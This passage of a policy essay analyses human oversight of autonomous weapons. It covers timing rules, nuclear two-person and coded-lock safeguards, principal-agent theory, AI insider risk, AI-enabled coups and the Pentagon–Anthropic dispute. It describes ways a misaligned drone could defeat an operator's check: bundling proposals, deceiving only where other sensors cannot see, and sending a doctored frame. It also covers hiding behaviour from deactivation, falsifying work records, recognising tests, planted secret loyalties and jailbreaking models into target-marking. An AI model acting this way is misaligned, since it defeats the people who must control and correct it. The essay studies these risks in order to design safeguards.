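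This would weaken the machine's influence without removing it, since the coached debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points. It would also have a drawback when the machine is honest and the officer is wrong, because the machine could not explain why the officer should reconsider.

### Five seconds to decide

In April 2026 ARI proposed that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI bases the five-second minimum on research into how fast people grasp a situation. It reports that people with less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of what is happening. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less and less.

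One cited study tested drivers in a laboratory simulation of automated driving. A driver who looks up at the road has to take in where the other cars are. An officer overseeing lethal force has to take in the situation and also decide whether the machine's description of it is true, which may require information from another source.

ARI's own account of the Patriot also counts against its five-second minimum. It writes that operators with ten seconds or less cannot process a recommendation and override it, so manual and automatic modes are effectively the same. The crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds. A five-second minimum would not have helped them, and the exemption for time-critical defence might have covered their battery anyway. ARI concedes that its minimum does not guarantee meaningful oversight, but argues that training and better displays are useless to an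 operator who has no time.

A misaligned machine could comply with the rule while defeating its purpose. If it sent five proposals at once, the officer would have five seconds for all of them, or one second each. Officers may also undermine the rule. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, published a prediction that people in systems running at machine speed will bundle decisions together, defer too much to AI and change its settings without permission.

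It would be better to base the window on how long independent information takes to arrive. If a second aircraft needs four minutes to look at a parked truck, the officer needs more than four minutes, and a limit on open requests would stop the machine from filling that time with more of them. The weapon should also hold fire when nobody answers. ARI wants human approval to be the default, but a delay alone does not achieve that, since a weapon could wait five seconds and then fire if nobody has objected.

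A five-second delay would barely hinder most attacks on the ground, so the rule is worth having as protection against the fastest mistakes. For missiles heading towards a city, even five seconds may be too long, and no second aircraft will arrive in time. In that case, the officer's approval offers little protection against a misaligned machine, whatever minimum delay Congress sets.

### Why the check is weakest against the most capable machine

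The five conditions are easiest to meet when the system is crude. Such a system cannot time its proposals, choose the most misleading picture or win an argument, but trials are likely to expose it before it enters service. A system that can deceive its examiners can probably also deceive an officer. A critic can therefore argue that human oversight stops only the systems that testing would have stopped anyway.

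One reply is that an officer with independent sensors does not have to out-argue the machine. If those sensors show a red cross, the officer can see it however persuasive the drone's explanation is. The agent that UK AISI caught using fake identities was a better programmer than many people, but the maintainer it tried to pressure still refused its code, which someone else had publicly challenged.

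How much the extra pictures help depends on what information the drone has about the other sensors. Suppose that other aircraft can see 40 per cent of the targets. If the drone has data on which ones, it can choose to deceive the officer only about the other 60 per cent, and the extra pictures prevent none of its attacks. Without that data, each attempt carries a 40 per cent risk that another aircraft's picture will contradict it. The army should therefore keep the movements of its other aircraft from the drone, which will be difficult if the army also wants one AI system to plan all its flights.

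Requiring approval also forces a deceptive drone to leave evidence, because it has to send a picture and a label of the target before it can fire. Without that evidence, the destruction of an ambulance could pass for an accident. If the army also stores the drone's full recording where the drone cannot alter it, investigators may find that twelve frames showed the cross on the ambulance and that the drone sent a thirteenth that did not. One such case could be chance, but several would justify grounding every drone that runs the same software.

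Even a poor check is likely to expose a machine that has to get repeated deceptions past it. The officer who studies one proposal in ten at random has only an 8 per cent chance of catching any one deception, but an 81 per cent chance of catching at least one of twenty. A machine that can predict this might not attempt deception, and the check would then save lives without anyone using the veto.

Evidence is much less useful against a machine that needs to deceive people only once. If the strike starts a war, the recording will help people understand the disaster only after it has happened. A machine that does harm by holding its fire may not need approval at all, so the army would have to record the targets the machine did not propose. The records also need protection, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of their work.

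The critic also assumes that every misaligned machine that passes its trials is a good deceiver. Some will misbehave only because they meet conditions in war that the trials did not include. The drone that learned to attack convoys might label the ambulance correctly and propose it as a target anyway, and an officer could easily stop the attack. Most of the agents that broke rules in 2026 made little effort to hide it from people.

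The value of the check therefore depends on the mix of openly and deceptively misaligned weapons that enter service. Suppose five of every hundred weapon designs are misaligned, four openly and one deceptively, and each would kill the same number of people. If an officer prevents 80 per cent of the deaths from the four openly misaligned designs and 5 per cent of those from the deceptive one, the check prevents 65 per cent of all the deaths. If trials remove three of the openly misaligned designs but miss the deceptive one, the check prevents about 43 per cent of the deaths from the remaining two. That is still more than the better check achieved in the break-even example.

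Better testing would lower that figure by removing the remaining openly misaligned systems. More capable models would also lower it if a larger share of the misaligned ones could deceive. An army therefore could not assume that a check that worked on one generation of weapons would work on the next.

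## How armed forces guard against disloyal people

Armed forces already guard against skilled and trusted people who might misuse their position, and their strictest rules apply to nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order that governs the builders of US warheads, distinguishes safety from "use control". Safety rules deal with unintended harm, such as from a technician's slip, while use control deals with deliberate, malevolent acts, such as setting off a weapon without authority.

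To limit accidents, the order caps the chance of a premature nuclear detonation at one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in a credible accident. For deliberate misuse, the public text requires measures to prevent malevolent acts but sets no probability limit. A classified annex specifies how long the locks must delay someone trying to defeat them. Delay is a more useful measure than probability here because saboteurs don't strike at a steady rate. The performance argument uses only error rates to evaluate autonomous weapons.

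### Two people, screening and coded locks

The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* describes a two-person rule that applies whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. At least two certified people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to detect a wrong or unauthorised act, so a cook could not serve as the second person while a technician alters a warhead.

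Suppose one technician in 1,000 would tamper with a weapon if left alone. If the army pairs technicians at random and their loyalties are independent, both will be disloyal in one pair in a million. A disloyal technician looking for an accomplice also takes a risk, because nearly every colleague he approaches will be loyal and have a duty to report him.

The rule also catches honest mistakes, but it makes no exception for even the best technicians. An army that worried only about mistakes could let them work alone once their error rates were low enough.

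The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets out how the armed forces screen people who work with nuclear weapons, partly to protect the weapons from "insider threats". Before certifying candidates, an official reviews their security investigation, personnel file and health records, and interviews them. Candidates take drug tests and must show technical skill, sound judgement and "allegiance to the United States". Some who work on nuclear command and control also face random polygraph tests. Certified personnel must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, and they undergo a new investigation every five years.

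Armed forces scrutinize the most capable people most closely. Someone with access to a weapon and enough technical knowledge to tamper with it undetected must normally be eligible for top-secret information, while someone with access but no such knowledge need only be eligible for secret information. Under the performance argument, by contrast, a machine would face fewer checks as it became more capable.

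Officials can also remove someone without proof of misconduct. If the certifying official loses confidence in a person's reliability, that person loses certification, subject to review by a more senior official. The Pentagon's rules for AI, by contrast, require a way to deactivate systems that have already shown unintended behaviour.

Nobody can observe loyalty directly, so officials look for signs of unreliability. The recommended form for annual reports lists nine reasons for removing people, including financial trouble, alcohol and security violations, but not disloyalty.

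Coded locks limit what even two disloyal people working together could do. A permissive action link keeps a nuclear weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. Crews of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers also need a code sent from outside after the president has authorised a strike.

Modern warheads also contain two switches called stronglinks. Each blocks electrical energy from reaching the parts that detonate the weapon until it receives a particular pattern of pulses, and locks up if the pattern is wrong. One responds to the expected flight path. The other requires a signal of human intent, which a person must enter and designers are not allowed to store in the weapon.

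Stronglinks mainly guard against accidents such as lightning strikes, but the idea would suit an autonomous weapon. A drone that needed its operator's code to fire would gain nothing by killing the operator, though it could still gain by deceiving them. The army would have to require a new code for each engagement, because a single code at launch would let the drone choose its targets afterwards.

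Nuclear agencies check equipment as well as people. The Department of Energy runs a programme to find components, including chips and software, that someone has subverted. The programme covers sabotage that would stop a weapon from working when ordered.

### The always/never problem

These safeguards can also stop a weapon from working when its owner needs it. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls this the always/never dilemma. He told the US Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) that a nuclear force must always be able to strike when ordered, even after a devastating attack, and must never be used by accident or without authority. Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet. For example, letting junior commanders launch on their own authority would make it harder for an enemy to disarm the country with a first strike,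 but would raise the risk of an unauthorised launch.

As an invented example, suppose an officer fails to carry out a valid order 1 per cent of the time and would launch without an order 0.1 per cent of the time. If a launch requires two officers, and each decides independently, the chance that a valid order fails nearly doubles, to about 2 per cent, but the chance of an unauthorised launch falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million.

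States give up some readiness in this way, but only up to a point. The Department of Defense acknowledges that designers trade safety features against performance, so some warheads lack safety features that are available. A less sensitive explosive, for instance, is too heavy and bulky for some weapons.

Tight control can also weaken oversight, because subordinates who find the rules too restrictive develop workarounds that their superiors may not know about. Feaver calls this the "paradox of control". For example, an air-defence crew that had to enter a code for every shot might write a script to enter it automatically. The army would then have taken the time to design a check that gave it no protection.

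Feaver also told the senators that removing people from the launch sequence altogether has been technically possible for decades. He said every generation of strategic leaders had understood that this would be "foolhardy in the extreme", because people add risks but can also reduce them. This is a strong precedent for keeping a human check even where speed matters greatly.

The nuclear example is a weaker precedent for air defence. A single unauthorised nuclear detonation could start a war that threatens civilisation, and years pass without a launch order, so the safeguards seldom delay anything. In a battery that faces 1,000 drones a year, delay would leave the crew less time to stop each one. The nuclear example therefore supports human approval for rare and grave decisions better than for every interception. Feaver favours reforms that buy time to decide, such as missile defences that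 let a president wait before retaliating. Radars placed further forward might also give a battery's crew more time.

### Feaver's theory of armed servants

Civilian governments face a broader form of this problem with their armed forces. In a 1996 article, Feaver described it as how to keep a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask but subordinate enough to do only what they authorise (abstract reproduced in Contemporary Thinkers' *Samuel Huntington*). Huntington, another political scientist, had proposed professionalism as the solution in 1957. Civilians would leave officers alone in military matters, and officers would obey whoever held legitimate power.

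In *Armed servants*, Feaver (2003) argues that obedience is not automatic. He treats civilian leaders as principals and the military as their agent, which may want something different from what they want. Civilian leaders cannot observe everything the military does, so they have to decide how closely to monitor it and whether to punish it. Officers decide whether to obey partly based on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish disobedience.

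*Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens 2003) summarises the theory, in which an agent is "working" when it does what the principal wants and "shirking" when it pursues its own goals. Shirking includes stalling and leaking to the press as well as open disobedience. The harder it is to monitor agents, the less intrusive the monitoring is likely to be. During the Cold War, civilians and officers wanted quite different things, but officers mostly complied because monitoring was fairly easy and they expected to be punished if they disobeyed. They expected this because President Truman had dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, even though MacArthur was a popular hero.

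In the simplest model, an agent shirks when the gain is greater than the punishment multiplied by the chance of detection. If an officer values getting his way at 10 and a ruined career at −100, a chance of detection above 10 per cent will deter him. If the worst he expects is a reprimand that he values at −20, the chance must be above 50 per cent.

The theory's terms have counterparts for an autonomous weapon.

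| Term | Civilian leaders and officers | Commander and autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The president or defence secretary | The commander, on behalf of the state |
| Agent | The officers | The weapon and its software |
| Gap in preferences | Officers prefer a different policy | Training produced a goal that the commander does not intend |
| Working | Officers do what civilians want | The weapon pursues the commander's goal |
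| Shirking | Disobedience, delay, leaks | Wrongful strikes, withheld fire, misleading reports |
| Monitoring | Reports, inspections, questions | Trials, records, an officer who reviews each shot |
| Punishment | Dismissal or a ruined career | Retraining or deactivation |

In these terms, the performance argument is that an agent no longer needs to be monitored because it behaved well when it was. But under Feaver's theory, a disloyal officer who expects to be caught misbehaving will build the same good record as a loyal one.

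The prediction about the cost of monitoring fits what has happened in AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them. An army with thousands of drones would probably face the same pressure to let software do the reviewing.

Punishment is harder to apply to machines. The threat of deactivation might deter a machine that needed to stay in service to achieve its goal, but it would also give that machine a reason to hide its behaviour or resist. It would not deter a machine that could achieve its goal with one strike. MacArthur's dismissal worked as a warning because other officers knew about it and cared about their careers. Deactivating one drone does not change how the others behave unless somebody tells or retrains them, and retraining may only teach them to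 avoid detection. A commander therefore has to rely more on preventing harmful acts than on punishing them.

Punishing an agent may also do the principal too much harm. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares MacArthur with General Colin Powell, who obstructed President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Powell was popular and politically skilled, and he kept his post. An army that used one model for all its air defences might be just as reluctant to switch it off, even if it had good reason to suspect the model.

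Soldiers obey for reasons besides fear of punishment. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of each armed service to agency theory. For a machine, the nearest equivalent to that culture is training that gives it the right goals, but an army that relied on such training would be assuming that it had worked.

### The claim that machines do not mutiny

Machines do not mutiny or desert, so one might think them safer than soldiers, as Hill and Gerras expect authoritarian governments to do.

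Many human causes of disloyalty do not apply to drones. A drone does not go hungry, miss its family or resent an officer who treats it badly, and an enemy cannot bribe it. With a weapon as simple as a homing missile, the army needs to worry about faults and hacking but not about rebellion.

Applying the claim to a more capable machine means assuming that the machine has the same objective as its principal, which is the first part of the assumption of fidelity. Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone had no human grievances, but it could score more points by disobeying.

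The attack on Hugging Face resembled a mutiny in some ways, because hundreds of agents joined an operation that OpenAI had not authorised. They seem to have been mostly trying to get a high score, so they did not need to be hostile towards OpenAI to disobey it together.

Human mutinies also tend to give some warning, because mutineers have to recruit one another and any of them may inform on the rest. Copies of a model that shared a goal might not need to communicate. An army usually loses deserters one at a time, and their weapons stay behind, whereas a misaligned fleet keeps its weapons. The claim also implies that every refusal is a defect, although a soldier who refuses an unlawful order can protect civilians.

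### How far the safeguards carry over

The two-person rule fails if the second "person" is a copy of the machine it is meant to watch. If one technician in 1,000 is disloyal, as assumed earlier, two independent technicians will both be disloyal in one pair in a million. Two copies with the same goal will both be disloyal in one case in 1,000, the same rate as a single copy. Nuclear rules already address part of this problem by letting people start work on interim certification before their investigation is finished, but forbidding two such people from being paired. An army could similarly forbid a system with unverified goals from approving another such system's shots.

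A person is a more independent partner only if they can detect a bad proposal. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agent was secretly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. They suggest that companies insert flawed proposals and measure how often staff override them. An army could test strike approvals this way, using false targets on which no weapon can fire. Some should look as convincing as genuine targets, because a test containing only obvious mistakes would not show whether officers can catch subtle ones.

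Machines are difficult to screen because they have no life history. A security investigator can study a person's finances, police record and earlier jobs, and knows from experience which of these tend to predict trouble. A new model has records of its training and trials, but nobody knows which features of those records predict misalignment in war. Any service record also applies only to a particular version of the model. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, no version will have a record longer than six months, which is a tenth of the interval between investigations of a nuclear technician.

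Machines are easier to investigate than people in some ways. Engineers can run the same model through 10,000 versions of a scenario, changing one detail at a time and erasing its memory after each run. A human candidate would remember the first test and might describe it to others. Engineers can also examine a model's internal activity, though researchers have not shown that current methods can reliably identify its goals.

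Shared goals also make one discovery more informative. If investigators find that one drone has a concealed goal, they have reason to suspect every copy and can withdraw them all, whereas they learn little about other officers when they expose a disloyal one.

These advantages matter most if the machine does not recognise its tests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation and misbehaves only once deployed. It concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This follows from the definition, but it leaves open how many misaligned systems would fit that definition. Some will fail their trials, and repeated testing is an easy way to find them.

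### AI agents as insider risks

Some AI safety researchers want governments to extend their programmes against disloyal staff to AI. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) defines an insider by authorised access and actions that can damage national security. AI models increasingly have such access. The US military runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.3 million users, some of whom have built agents that work with sensitive unclassified data.

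The memorandum's evidence that models could do the damage comes mostly from laboratory tests in which they leaked information, sabotaged work or tried to disable oversight. It acknowledges that a model that misbehaves in such a test will not necessarily do so in service. It also cites the case of Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed counterintelligence secrets to a hostile state and hid his actions for decades. Another example is Terry Childs, a network engineer in San Francisco who denied the city administrative control over parts of its own network. Childs's case is closer to the fear about AI models, because he used access his employer had given him to shut his employer out.

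Most existing rules define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so they may not cover a model with the same access. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues recommend three measures:

- testing each model in the setting where it will work, including attempts to make it misuse its access
- monitoring it continuously and blocking harmful actions
- adding controls that prevent harm even if the model evades the tests and the monitoring

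They also want agencies to decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and to keep checking its reliability after buying it. Agencies would then treat AI more like nuclear technicians, whose certification depends on continuing evaluation.

The memorandum's comparison does not depend on software having human motives. The US government's definition of insider risk covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so a clerk who carelessly leaks a secret is an insider risk despite having no hostile motive. A language model can be one too, even if it has none of the greed, ideology or resentment that drives spies.

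This answer justifies the label but blurs the difference between inaccuracy and disloyalty. A careless clerk does not look for another way to leak a secret after a colleague locks the cabinet, but a misaligned model might look for a way around a safeguard, whether or not it has anything like a motive. Its act would fit neither of the Department of Energy's categories, because it would be neither an honest mistake nor malevolent in the human sense. Use control is still the better model, because its measures are designed to withstand someone who keeps trying.

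The objection is stronger against some remedies than others. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues write that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. The damage may be the same, but many safeguards work only because people have human motives and weaknesses. Debt can be a warning sign in an officer because money tempts people, and an early conversation may help an officer who is angry or under strain. Neither has an obvious equivalent for a model. Other safeguards limit what a weapon can do whatever its goal is, such as a code that the weapon does not hold or a second picture from an aircraft that it does not control.

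## When commanders or suppliers are the danger

A drone that needs its operator's code cannot start an attack by itself, but it will attack whenever the operator enters the code, whether for good or bad reasons. An army that has prevented its weapons from pursuing goals of their own must therefore still decide whose goals they should serve. This choice matters most when a commander gives a criminal order, or when the company that built the weapon keeps some influence over what it does.

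### One order and four possible masters

Suppose a president who has lost an election orders the army to clear a square where 20,000 people are protesting peacefully. A general passes the order to a lieutenant who supervises fifty armed drones and does not want to fire. The constitution forbids the attack, and the manufacturer sold the drones on condition that nobody use them against civilians.

Suppose a general orders an unlawful strike and the lieutenant operating the drone refuses. A drone aligned with its operator holds fire, but the general can replace the lieutenant with someone willing. A drone aligned with the chain of command fires because the order came from the top. A drone aligned with the law holds fire no matter who gives the order. A drone aligned with its maker does what the company trained it to do, which in this case is also to hold fire.

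A drone meant to follow the law still depends on engineers to turn the law into instructions and on somebody to tell it what is happening in the square. The president will declare the peaceful crowd an insurrection and have the army's intelligence system label the people at the front as armed, and a drone that correctly applies the law to these false facts will fire.

The maker's wishes happen to protect the protesters. In another war, the same drone might refuse to strike a bridge that its government is legally allowed to destroy, because the company's unelected managers disapprove of the war.

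Whether the drone that fires is misaligned depends on who counts as its principal. It does what the president intends but violates the constitution of the state he is supposed to serve. This problem did not arise with the missile battery, because its commander and the state both wanted to defend the city.

A refusal can be just as ambiguous. Suppose all fifty drones hold their fire and report "target not lawful". They may have recognised an unarmed crowd, or a software fault may have produced the message. Or training may have given them a goal that firing would not serve, and they may report a legal reason because officers are likely to accept it. The message is the same in every case, so the commander cannot tell from it whether the refusal is conscientious or misaligned.

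When a drone refuses an order, a commander acting in good faith will usually be right to suspect a fault. Suppose an army gives its drones 10,000 orders a year, five of them unlawful. The drones refuse all five, but they also refuse one in 200 of the lawful orders. They therefore refuse about 55 orders a year, and only 9 per cent of those refusals are justified. Officers with that experience will want a way to override refusals, and the president can use the same override to carry out unlawful orders.

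Investigators could learn more by replaying the scene with different facts. If the drones still refuse when an armed column replaces the crowd, concern for unarmed people probably did not cause the refusal. But a machine that detects that the replay is a test may behave differently. The investigators also need time, and they must not answer to the president.

### What a ruler gains from a force that cannot refuse

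A president who relies on soldiers needs many of them to obey. If clearing a square took twenty units, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all twenty obeyed would be about 1 per cent. If copies of one model control the whole force, they will probably all obey or all refuse.

Soldiers in a real unit influence each other's decisions, so a few refusals may encourage others, and harsh punishment of the first may prevent more. Many soldiers would obey, since about half the troops in Arkin's survey would not commit to reporting a comrade, which takes less courage than defying a general. Still, a ruler cannot know beforehand how many soldiers will refuse, and that uncertainty may be enough to deter the ruler from giving the order.

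Hill and Gerras expect dictators to want autonomous systems for this reason, and add that such systems would increase central control. They expect Russia and China to want them anyway, because both countries have shrinking working-age populations. Hill and Gerras see this as a reason for the United States to lead in developing the technology. But they do not discuss the danger that an obedient force would be equally useful to an elected leader who meant to stay in office unlawfully.

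Amodei has warned of one leader commanding millions of drones. In a January 2026 essay he called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Unlike his objection about reliability, this one gets stronger as the engineering improves, because a perfectly reliable drone force would make the leader who commanded it more dangerous.

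*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the wider problem. People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would reduce that need. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that people would not discover until it was too late. A small group with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to plan a coup, hack opponents' systems and develop weapons.

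A secret loyalty is a hidden goal that somebody has deliberately planted in a model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want independent experts to audit models for such loyalties. They also want developers to make models refuse to help with coups, and they want governments to avoid giving one person control of the most powerful systems.

In a reply to *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter has to trust the AI with the whole operation and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. Similarly, a president who replaces disobedient lieutenants with drones loses the people who might have noticed the drones disobeying him. A successful coup might still look like evidence that the AI was well aligned, since it handed power to the person who had asked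 for it.

### Whether machines should be able to refuse

Soldiers' refusals can protect people from a criminal ruler, so one could also give weapons the power to refuse. A drone has no family for the secret police to threaten and no career to lose. If every copy of the drones' software refused the same unlawful order, the ruler could not go from unit to unit until he found one that would obey.

The main objection to weapons that can refuse to attack is that they conflict with human control, because they can overrule a person at the moment of decision. Aguirre also fears that such weapons could become impossible to correct. Designers could reduce the conflict by allowing the machine to withhold an attack that a person had ordered, but never to attack without an order or ignore an order to stop. An attack would then require both the person and the machine, much as two nuclear technicians must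 act together.

This arrangement suits a drone facing a crowd, because an hour's delay harms nobody. It is dangerous in air defence, where a battery controlled by a misaligned AI could cause deaths just by not firing.

The power to refuse also depends on whoever controls the software. A president could order engineers to remove that power or to change how the drones classify a crowd. The engineers might decline, but he would need only a handful of them to comply, whereas he would have needed thousands of soldiers.

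Current models also don't refuse reliably. In tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, some models that resisted marking military targets in drone images complied once the testers said it was a game, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

A machine's ability to refuse orders is therefore most useful where holding fire is safe. A ruler would have to alter the software before giving an order the machine would refuse, and doing so takes time and may leave evidence. But this safeguard would be a poor replacement for soldiers, because a few people could remove it from every weapon at once.

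### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments may see any such power as a threat, especially if a private company created it. The Pentagon's contracts for Anthropic's model Claude had always barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contracts, because it had no technical means of doing so and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

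In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and told him that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" unless it gave way within three days, and said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because the first implied that the company was a security risk and the second that Claude was essential to national security.

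Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and ordered the label, which the department formally issued on 3 March.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating with Anthropic, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation. He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors, and wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that at a December meeting the company had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make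 an exception to one of its limits.

Such a call would have given Anthropic its own human check on military operations. But the court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its two limits.

Anthropic submitted evidence that a deployed copy of Claude does not change and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and the hosting companies test before approving. The government did not rebut this evidence. On 17 March Michael still called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, and that the Pentagon could not trust the company.

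### Why two courts disagreed

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The law behind this version of the label covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system. Lin held that the law is directed at covert acts, not at openly insisting on contract terms. She also doubted that the government sincerely feared sabotage. The day after the Pentagon issued the label, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

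The Pentagon had also issued the label under a second law, which Anthropic had to challenge before a federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court upheld the label 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers manipulation by "any person", which the majority took to include a supplier with no hostile intent. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

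The majority also relied on past refusals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the Pentagon feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate during operations. Lin had described what seems to be the same episode, in which researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The refusals are therefore weak evidence about the military version. But the Pentagon's fear is reasonable for any system that can refuse, as the missile battery shows.

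Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the second law also requires malicious intent. At the May hearing, she had called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The case was still pending in late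 November.

The Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic under the second law, although Lin's ruling bars it from using the first. In September, the Pentagon planned to move all its classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A new supplier may also set limits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

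### The danger the government left out

Throughout the dispute, the government argued that Claude might stop serving the Pentagon because Anthropic wanted it to, not that Claude might have goals that neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic intended. Yet the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed among the undisputed facts that language models can "diverge from the goals of the people that trained them", and that this risk grows when they act with little supervision.

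This fact did little to help the government in court, because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. A danger that all models share cannot justify blacklisting one company, and replacing Claude with a competitor's model will not remove it.

Two of the appeals judges came closer to the problem of misalignment. Judge Gregory Katsas said at the hearing that, whatever one thought of Anthropic, "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their ruling also accepted that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic could not reach the model afterwards. But Anthropic trained Claude that way deliberately, whereas a misgeneralised goal would be an accident that the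 company might not know about.

Lin noted that the government never explained why the Pentagon's own tests would miss a hidden bias. The government could have pointed out that a model may recognise a test, or that a saboteur may plant a goal that activates only in conditions the testers do not try. A poisoned update is therefore technically plausible, though the government had no good evidence that Anthropic would supply one.

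### Which human checks answer which danger

An operator's veto can stop an unlawful attack that a machine proposes, but it does not restrain an operator who wants to carry one out. Someone else needs to check the operator's power.

| Danger | Does the operator's veto help? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon has a goal of its own | Yes, if the operator has information the weapon does not control | Limits on range and ammunition |
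| The operator wants to attack unlawfully | No | A second person who must approve, or a code from outside the unit |
| The commander or ruler orders an unlawful attack | Only if the operator refuses and is hard to replace | Many people whose consent the attack needs, some of them outside the chain of command |
| The supplier has planted a goal or kept a way into the software | Sometimes, if the harm is visible in the target | Inspection of every new version, no connection to the supplier, and weapons from several suppliers |

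Some of these measures work against each other. Cutting every connection to the supplier prevents it from interfering in a lawful war, but also removes a company that might have obstructed an unlawful one. The "all lawful uses" standard would not permit an attack on peaceful protesters, but if the Pentagon alone decides what is lawful, the standard restrains it only as far as its own officials and lawyers are willing to object.

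Against a criminal ruler, the number of people who must agree matters more than how carefully each one reviews a target. An army with 10,000 drones and an operator for each needs 10,000 people to obey. If each operator supervises 1,000 drones, the army needs only ten, and a ruler can probably find ten people willing to obey. Every drone still has a human on the loop, and the operators might catch most of the machines' mistakes, but the army has lost most of the protection that came from soldiers refusing orders.

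This protection may seem small if one counts only expected deaths. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that a ruler orders a massacre of 10,000 people, and that soldiers' refusals would save half of them. The refusals then save five lives a year on average, while in the break-even example the officer's approvals caused 50 extra deaths. This comparison leaves out what a ruler could do in the decades after a successful massacre, when nobody could remove him. Even so, the possibility that soldiers would refuse to carry out a massacre is a weak reason for making an officer approve every shot at an incoming missile.

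To keep a president from turning attack drones on his own country, an army could lock them against any use inside its borders until several officials, at least one of them outside the president's control, had entered their codes. A battery that fires only at incoming missiles and drones would not need the lock, so its shots would not be delayed. The officials would have to be able to unlock the attack drones quickly if an enemy invaded, because the army would then need them inside the country. Most of Ukraine's drones, for example, fight on Ukrainian territory. The engineers who maintain the lock would also need protection from the president, who could otherwise order them to remove it.
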